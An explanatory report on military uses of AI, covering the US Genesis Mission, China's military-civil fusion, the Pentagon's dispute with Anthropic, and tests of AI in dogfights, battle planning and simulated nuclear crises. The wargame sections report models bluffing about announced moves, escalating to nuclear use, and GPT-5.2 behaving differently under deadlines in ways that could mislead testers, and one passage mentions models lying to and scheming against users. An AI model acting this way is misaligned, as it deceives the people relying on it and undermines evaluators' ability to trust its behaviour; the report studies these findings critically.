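The programme has two parts, according to a mid-2026 description by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The department is building a shared platform that combines its data, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. Teams are meant to use it on 26 challenges, drawn largely from existing work at the department's 17 national laboratories. In one, AI would help design, license and build nuclear reactors at least twice as fast. Others concern fusion energy, the electricity grid, water supply and the cost of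 cleaning up nuclear waste.

Several challenges are military, since the department maintains the country's nuclear weapons. One would create a computer model of the whole weapons complex to shorten the back-and-forth between designing a new weapon and producing it. Another would use AI to find and certify materials for nuclear weapons more quickly. A third would combine radiation sensors, simulations and intelligence reports so that officials could respond to a nuclear threat in hours instead of days. The War Department has taken part in the programme since July 2026.

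Even if Genesis meets its goal of doubling productivity in ten years, or growth of about 7 per cent a year, it will fall far short of the tenfold speed-up that the dominance doctrine relies on. The goal also covers the whole country. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Gil told a meeting he wanted to double the results of the $1 trillion that the United States spends on research and development each year. His own Office of Science received $8.4 billion, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission*, which is less than 1 per cent of that spending.

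The Genesis Mission's funding is modest compared with the Manhattan Project's. By mid-2026 the Department of Energy had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited bids for another $294 million for the challenges. In July, the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reported nearly 300 winners from all 50 states. A last round in October, announced in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), brought the first year's total to 297. If the department awarded the full $294 million, the average project got about $1 million.

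The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support the programme in 2027. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November offered up to about $468 million for Genesis work, which would be about 0.4% of a Manhattan-sized budget. Other funding sources are larger. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, though it is unclear how much of this is new money, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar support. IFP counted at least 24 partner organisations in mid-2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. By November, Gil said the programme's consortium had around 70 members.

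Most of the early funding came from the department's regular research budget, so other scientists worried about their share. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil told FedScoop that the programme was "limited by funding".

After a year, the Genesis Mission's results were mainly organisational. It had received more than 5,000 proposals and opened its platform, and teams had cleaned up hundreds of datasets for AI systems to use. These are sensible first steps, but none of them measures whether American science has become more productive. A year is also a short time for a programme that Gil calls a decade-long endeavour.

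### One goal or twenty-six

IFP's main criticism was that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". It wanted the department to choose a handful of challenges, set numerical targets and decide whether the platform or the challenges came first. The order matters because a team cleaning up nuclear waste needs one laboratory's records and one supercomputer, while a general platform for materials science would have to connect equipment across the country. The list was also confusing because the department's call for proposals named 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

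The department has instead spread Genesis across many projects. By November, Gil was talking about 33 national challenge projects, and at the meeting MeriTalk described, he and two laboratory directors declined to judge Genesis by any single great achievement. One reason, as IFP itself explains, is that each laboratory works on different problems and has its own defenders in Congress, so the department could lose votes with every challenge it drops.

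A better argument for a long list is that Genesis resembles the wartime OSRD, which ran dozens of programmes, more than it resembles the bomb project. Like OSRD, Genesis pays outside teams and lets them choose their methods, and the teams usually keep the rights to their inventions while the government gets permission to use them. But OSRD worked for armed forces that were fighting a war and could tell within months whether a radar set was any good. Many of the Genesis challenges have no such customer, including the one for a tool that predicts how underground oil and gas reservoirs behave, though that tool might still be valuable.

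IFP's criticism is strongest if Genesis is supposed to be a Manhattan Project aimed at military advantage, because the programme spreads a small budget thinly across 26 challenges, most of which have little to do with weapons. That number of challenges may be reasonable if the aim is to get national laboratories to use AI.

### Military-civil fusion in China

China has tried to make the mobilisation of civilian science permanent. In the mid-2010s Xi Jinping raised "military-civil fusion" to a national strategy. The policy aims to remove the barriers between the civilian economy and the defence industry, so that universities and private companies share research, equipment and staff with the armed forces, and military technology flows back to civilian firms. In 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, led by Xi, to oversee the policy.

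Unlike the Manhattan Project, the policy has no single weapon as its goal, no deadline and no central laboratory, and it is meant to work in peacetime. This approach may suit AI better if AI is a general-purpose technology, because the army would benefit from thousands of applications that no planner could list in advance.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often describe the policy's ambitions as if China had already achieved them. State-owned defence companies guard their contracts, secrecy rules keep newcomers out, and the army is hard to sell to. Later evidence suggests that some of these barriers have fallen. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined nearly 3,000 AI-related military contract notices from 2023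 and 2024. They found many young private companies and civilian universities among the winners, alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The notices do not show whether the products worked well.

The Chinese Communist Party can also put pressure on a reluctant company in ways that an American president cannot. A Chinese laboratory might delay or send its second-best engineers, but it seems very unlikely to publish a list of military uses it would not allow and then sue the defence ministry.

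### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses", according to a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that operate without human control.

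The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use the technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that a vendor should not dictate military operations. On this view, Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and a commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse an order. Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with scattered personal data. If he was right, allowing any lawful use would also allow unsafe ones.

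The talks broke down in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later, on 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The designation threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and, more importantly, Anthropic's business with every company that supplies the armed forces. Hegseth sent two formal notices on 4 March, each under a different law.

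Yet the military kept using Claude for a time, including to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This may only reflect the time it takes to remove software, but the government also kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding security flaws. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

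Anthropic sued in two courts because of the two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the government had argued Anthropic might keep a back door into models installed in national security systems. Lin found that it had no such access. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but concluded that it had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. She also thought the government had contradicted itself, since officials had wanted to compel Anthropic to supply its technology days before calling it a threat.

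The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the notice under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Because Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the department believed its contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but those intentions did not matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain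 risk*.

The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid its contractors to use it in work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners so that it could apply to any contractor. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

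Michael defended the label again on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading and valued the company at almost $2 trillion. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, work that much of the Pentagon's supply chain does. Those limits are much broader than the two that Anthropic says it insisted on. If Anthropic's account is right, it was willing to do nearly all the military work the government wanted, but if Michael's is right, the Pentagon was paying for a tool that many of its own suppliers couldn't use.

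The dispute is mixed evidence on whether a state can command privately held science. The government could exclude Anthropic, and the courts have so far let it do so within the Pentagon. But exclusion didn't get the government what it had asked for, which was Claude without the two restrictions. Using the Defense Production Act might have, but the government never carried out its threat to do so, and nobody knows whether a court would let it force a company to change how a model behaves. The government also had less financial leverage than it had over its contractors in the 1940s, when it owned the plants. A $200 million contract matters little to a company worth $2 trillion, although losing other defence suppliers as customers might matter more.

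The test was also weak because the Pentagon could turn to other AI companies, so it didn't show how far the Pentagon would go to get a model that nobody else could supply. In a war for national survival, or if one company were far ahead of the rest, a president would probably push harder and the courts might well defer. Anthropic's staff might also decide that the danger justified the work. Aschenbrenner assumes some such change of mood in describing his project.

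### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controlling advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic, which had lost in the appeals court four days earlier, among them. Trump followed the accord on 4 October with a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's work on the technology. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names the other three members as Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Michael.

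The force is a committee and, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, will not operate as a research laboratory. Its first task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. However, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests some sympathy with the argument for a race.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, including misuse by foreign states. This could help with the security problem that worries Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers, though prosecutors usually act only after a theft. Neither body brings researchers or computers under government control. Clayton's report, due at the start of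 February 2027, could recommend going further, and Michael will be one of the four people responsible for it.

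## Air combat, battle planning and crisis simulations: how AI performs in tests

Public evidence of how well AI does military work comes mostly from tests. AI has beaten people in close air combat and battle planning, though the test conditions often favoured it. In simulated nuclear crises, it is hard to say what would count as doing well.

### Dogfights

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had spent less than a year training programs to fly simulated F-16s in close combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament. Its program then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none.

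The program, Falco, learned by trial and error. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, it trained for about five weeks in total, fighting billions of dogfights against 102 other programs with different goals and ways of flying. It won by manoeuvring hard from the start and taking difficult shots, often nearly head-on, with better aim than any human.

The simulation helped Falco by giving it perfect information about both aircraft, which a real pilot has to piece together from sensors and eyesight. Falco also didn't have to decide when to fire, because it scored damage whenever the enemy was inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. But the simulation helped Banger too, since he sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and never felt the g-forces that would have strained him in a real cockpit. He thought his training had held him back, because safety rules forbid pilots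 from passing within 500 feet of each other or taking certain head-on shots. Falco didn't follow those rules, which may be a real advantage because they wouldn't apply in a war.

Unlike Falco, Banger could adapt during the contest. In the last fight he dropped to the minimum permitted altitude, where Heron's earlier programs had often failed, but Heron had fixed that weakness. With only five fights, he had little time to find another. The programme's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

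The next tests used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI programs first flew in December 2022. DARPA announced in April 2024 that it had fought a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, which suggests that moving from the simulator to the air took a lot of work. DARPA did not say who won, so the flights are better evidence that AI can fly a fighter safely than that it can outfight a person.

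Later work has moved to combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles and often don't know exactly where the enemy is. DARPA began a programme for such fights with several aircraft on each side. In 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI program fly a Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range exercises, again with a safety pilot.

AI that is good at dogfighting is unlikely to give a state much lasting advantage. A small company beat Lockheed Martin at dogfighting with a few weeks of training, and a rival state could do the same. Tim Grayson, a DARPA office director, told Aviation Week that the agency had chosen dogfighting because it is a "closed-world problem", with fixed rules and a clear score. He thought machines were still a long way from battle management, or deciding which forces should do what.

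### Battle planning

Five years later, in 2025, the US Air Force tested software on exactly that in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified.

In a U.S. Air Force battle management experiment, AI software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The software was about as accurate as the people, after only two weeks of development. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time,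 though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. That many options could be a burden, because at 70 per cent someone would have to find the 90 bad ones among 300.

DASH 3, in September 2025, asked for whole courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, gives these results:

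| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The comparison favors the software because it sets the best tool against people in general. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The Air Force also judged the plans itself, and its score measures how many plans the evaluators thought would work, not how many would have beaten an enemy.

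Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the best software retained but people tended to forget under pressure. But the company behind the top-scoring tool had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written orders into a form its program could use. The data were unclassified substitutes for real data, and staff added bad weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it.

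The result still matters despite these caveats, because people in war often face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, and the best software handled both. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), although algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors.

Even so, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for making an executable plan. If every step took equally long, doing this step instantly would shorten the process by about 8 per cent. The Air Force planned another series of experiments for 2026.

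In 2024 two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, had versions of the language model GPT-4 plan an attack in a military adaptation of the strategy game StarCraft II. The models produced plans within seconds and did better at completing the mission than programs trained by trial and error, but their plans lost more friendly troops. A commander would prefer these plans only if the objective were worth the extra losses.

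### Payne's nuclear crises

Researchers have no agreed way to score how well a model handles a nuclear crisis, so they mostly record what it chooses. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five language models studied tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons.

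*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced a move and then chose one in private. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a hidden number, such as 350 for nuclear threats against enemy forces, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

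The models reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of games and 850 or higher in 76 per cent. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

| Model | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached 1,000 | Action matched announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
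| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost to both rivals every time. In games set to end on a fixed turn, it won six of eight and always reached at least 450. A developer that tested the model only without deadlines might have thought it safe.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that Payne was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in the range from 200 to 500 it went further 70 per cent of the time. Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but attacked only with conventional forces. On turn 19, just after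 Gemini had noted GPT-5.2's habit of not following through, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes. Payne leaves open whether it had planned this.

The evidence for deception is weaker than these examples suggest. Payne's game asked for an announcement and an action separately and allowed them to differ, which encourages bluffing. Some of Gemini's talk of unpredictability also echoed its role, since the game described one of the leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about when players saw announcements. According to one part, they could weigh an opponent's announcement before seeing its action, but according to another, they saw it only after both had moved. If the second is right, a false announcement could build a reputation but could not mislead anyone about the current turn. And on turn 19, GPT-5.2's announcement matched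 the move it chose.

### Did the game cause the escalation?

The headline figure of 95 per cent counts any move at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, even if it only threatens to destroy cities. It also counts accidents. When a player made a nuclear move, even just announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that move with one up to three steps more aggressive. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

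A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. The average game had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. With a 9 per cent chance, the share would rise to Payne's 95 per cent.

More importantly, the rules rewarded escalation. The player that made the more aggressive move usually gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. The score counted territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. A player that conceded was therefore likely to lose, which makes the models' refusal to concede less surprising. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In one, the players read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear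 action".

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that such instructions matter. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border crisis between nuclear powers and let them set their own goals. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear war. However, they ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move instead of choosing from a menu, which may also help explain why the results differ from Payne's.

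The rules can't fully explain the results, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude's game against Gemini ended after 16 turns, by which time a player had threatened to destroy cities.

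A larger test avoids the scoring problem by requiring a single recommendation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and put every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

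The models' answers were unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea. That may reflect a sensible reading of North Korea's position or just what people have written about it, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

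### From a game to real advice

In a real crisis, a model would more likely summarise intelligence or compare options for a leader than make the decision. The leader might ignore its advice, or trust it too much because it sounded confident. The European Leadership Network argues that researchers should prioritise studying how AI influences real people making hard decisions. Payne's game had no human players, so it cannot show whether a model's advice would make a leader more or less aggressive.

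A model may also repeat history instead of working out what to do. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game. This is a particular problem for nuclear crises, since none has ended in a nuclear exchange that could serve as a guide. Small changes in the prompt can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

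Human players are an imperfect standard too, because wargames encourage them to act more than they would in reality, as League and Dawson note. Still, an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in the same US–China wargame.

The simulations are still useful because they show that the models are sensitive to deadlines and objectives, and real crises have both. This sensitivity could also matter to rivals. League and Dawson suggest that a state that knew which models its adversary used, and for what, might better predict that adversary's decisions. A government that relied heavily on a commercially available model might therefore reveal some of its thinking.

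### Prediction and judgement

The tests share a weakness as evidence about war, because each gave the AI clearer information or goals than a real war would. Falco had perfect information, the best DASH tool had clean data, and Payne's models had a score to maximise. Real enemies hide, jam sensors and plant decoys, as the North Vietnamese did on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. They also change their tactics once they have seen a system work. Allies and ministries may disagree about their goals.

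*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, explains why this matters more as AI improves. A summary from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, lists the four parts of a decision in their account: data about the situation, a prediction from those data, a judgement about what to do given one's goals, and the action itself. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, just as cheaper cars make roads more valuable.

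Suppose a program is 90 per cent sure that a truck is a missile launcher. The commander should attack if the expected benefit of destroying a launcher exceeds the expected harm of hitting a civilian truck. If hitting a civilian truck is five times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, the threshold for attacking is 5/6, or about 83 per cent, so he should attack. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and he should hold fire. The program's prediction is the same in both cases, and the commander can't determine the right ratio from the image of the truck.

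Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will simply replace people in war. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, they call the overall effect of easier prediction on decisions "indeterminate", because an organisation can make more predictions without making better choices. Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints their conclusion that data and judgement will become attractive targets for an enemy, and that armed forces using AI will tend to become more complex. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect uncertainty and friction instead of quick robotic wars and decisive shifts in military power. If they are right, a lead in AI will most help states that already have reliable data and competent commanders.

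Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before models could reason at length about what to do. The software in DASH 3 weighed risk against fuel and time, and Payne's models produced arguments about credibility, alliances and the danger of a wider war. That is at least part of what Goldfarb and Lindsay meant by judgement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published an essay predicting that machine prediction and human judgement would become increasingly hard to tell apart in command decisions.

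Reasoning models have probably weakened the argument in cases where a commander's goals are clear and the task is to apply them. A model that is told how many losses are acceptable can compare hundreds of plans by that standard. But someone still has to set the standard, and the crisis tests suggest that this choice can matter more than the reasoning that follows. League and Dawson got a very different outcome when they gave one side an objective. The eight models in the nuclear benchmark also gave different advice about the same scenarios, so choosing a model partly means choosing how much risk to take.

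Speed might reduce the value of human judgement even if machines never judge as well as people. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects the speed and quality of decisions to be decisive. She wants commanders to shift between approving individual actions and supervising faster systems as the danger changes. Her essay contains no test data. DASH shows that software can produce options much faster than people, but it doesn't show that the side with more options wins. A commander given 300 options has more judging to do unless he lets the software choose.

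## RAND's model of AI warfare: numbers, hiding, command and cyber

Tests of AI pilots and planners measure one task at a time, so they reveal little about how a whole war would change if machines became good at nearly everything. Seven analysts at RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, addressed that broader question in January 2026 in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). They assume that human intelligence no longer limits what an armed force can do, and examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

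The assumption ignores the flaws of general-purpose models. Foreign Policy (2026) warns that they fail in unfamiliar ways, are vulnerable to manipulation, and have lied to and schemed against their own users. The assumption also ignores the years an armed force needs to buy, test and learn to use new equipment. But an extreme assumption can be useful, because whatever limits an army with unlimited intelligence will probably limit a real one too. RAND's conclusions about hiding and command mostly concern such limits. Its conclusion about numbers is less secure, because it depends on cheap robots that can fight well without pilots.

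### Lanchester's square law

The argument about numbers uses a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. Suppose J jets fight D drones, and every aircraft can find and shoot at any enemy. Each jet destroys drones at a rate b, and each drone destroys jets at a rate a. The two forces then shrink like this:

dD/dt = −bJ and dJ/dt = −aD.

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and gives bJ dJ = aD dD. Integrating both sides shows that bJ² − aD² stays constant throughout the battle. The drones run out first if this quantity is positive, and the jets do if it is negative. If q = b/a is the lethality of a jet relative to a drone, the jets' fighting strength is qJ² and the drones' is D².

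An extra aircraft adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy one more target to spread its fire across. Doubling a force's size therefore makes it four times as strong, while doubling its quality makes it only twice as strong.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from the RAND study in which 300 jets, each with nine times the quality of a drone, fight 950 cheaper drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference.

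In this calculation, a jet kills nine times as fast as a drone does. ScienceBlog wrongly describes this as each jet being able to kill nine enemies for every jet lost. The drones lose 646 aircraft and the jets lose all 300, or about 2.2 drones for each jet. If the jets destroyed nine drones for every loss, they would wipe out all 950 drones and lose about 106 jets.

The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would therefore have been enough to match it. Heitzenrater and colleagues suggest this is probably about the largest advantage in quality that anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent. The historical comparison is imprecise, though, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots, and Mustangs often caught the jets as they slowed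 to land.

A ceiling of nine on q is roughly consistent with the kill ratios of 10 or 20 to one that Vernon, in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, says are more common in air battles than even losses. If two forces of equal size fought to the end under the square law, those ratios would correspond to a q of only about 5 and 10, and ninefold quality would produce a kill ratio of about 17 to one. The F-15's record, which Vernon gives as 104 aircraft shot down without a loss, is harder to fit, although many of the aircraft it shot down belonged to much weaker air forces.

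### What cheap aircraft cost

ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A state could buy 4.7 robots for the price of one J-20, and since 4.7² is about 22, the J-20 would have to be 22 times as lethal as each robot to be worth its price. Robots save money because they need no ejection seats, life support or pilot training. An air force could also store them for years, as it does missiles, and test them occasionally. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more than its enemy to make up for poor quality. Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI could let that side field the larger force while spending less.

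The saving depends on which crewed aircraft the robotic one is compared with. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites an estimate of $25–30 million for one of the US Air Force's planned robotic wingmen, about a tenth of the original estimate for a new crewed fighter. But an F-35 costs about $80 million, roughly three times as much as the wingman. The F-35 would break even if it were roughly seven to ten times as lethal as the wingman, so ninefold quality might just justify its price.

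The robots also have to stay cheap. If officers double the price by adding better radar and longer range, the same budget buys half as many aircraft, which cuts the strength that comes from numbers to a quarter. Each aircraft would then have to be four times as lethal to compensate.

### When numbers stop counting

The square law assumes that both forces fight all at once. Changing that assumption, with the same aircraft and the same quality, reverses the result:

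| How the battle is fought | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| All 950 drones attack together | Drones | 304 |
| The drones attack in two waves of 475 | Jets | 200 |
| The drones attack in three waves of about 317 | Jets | 238 |
| Both sides fire blindly into an area | Jets | 194 |

Each wave in the table fights until one side has nothing left. Splitting the drones into just two waves turns a victory into a heavy defeat, so an air force with many drones also needs the bases, fuel and communications to bring them together.

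Concealment makes numbers matter less. If neither side can see individual targets, both can only fire into the area where the enemy probably is. A larger force still fires more, but it also puts more aircraft in the path of enemy fire, which cancels one of its two advantages. Fighting strength then becomes quality times numbers, a rule known as Lanchester's linear law. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700, against 950 for the drones. Numbers also matter less when there are too few targets within reach. Once every visible jet has several drones chasing it, another hundred drones add little.

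Distance reduces the number of aircraft that can fight at any one time. CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* uses a simple model of 15 basing arrangements to estimate how often American robotic aircraft could fly during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Suppose 950 drones fly from distant bases and only a third are over the battlefield at once, while the 300 jets fly from nearby bases and half are there. About 317 drones then face 150 jets. The jets have a strength of 202,500, about twice that of the drones.

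Damage does not rise evenly with the number of missiles fired. The U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer. In Hughes's model, each side fires a volley, and only the missiles that get past the other side's defences do damage. If a fleet can stop 100 missiles, an attack with 90 does no damage, but one with 150 gets 50 through. A state might therefore gain almost nothing from cheap missiles until it has enough to overwhelm the defence.

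Some jobs also depend more on a good sensor than on many aircraft. Atherton, in *U.S. Military Needs More Drones, Not Better Ones*, reports that three small drones working together usually could not match one large Reaper, especially in cloud or at night. Financial Times' *From 'Top Gun' to Ghost Bats* (2026) objects more directly that most combinations of robotic and piloted aircraft make a "less effective force mix" than spending the same money and people on more weapons and decoys for the piloted jets. This argues against buying many robotic aircraft, but it still favours buying something cheap in large numbers.

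### Hiding from better sensors

Many people expect AI to make hiding nearly impossible. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, who wrote that the world "is becoming one giant sensor". *Offset-X Evolved* (2025), by SCSP, a Washington group that studies technological competition, also predicts a transparent battlefield, with the advantage going to whoever adapts fastest.

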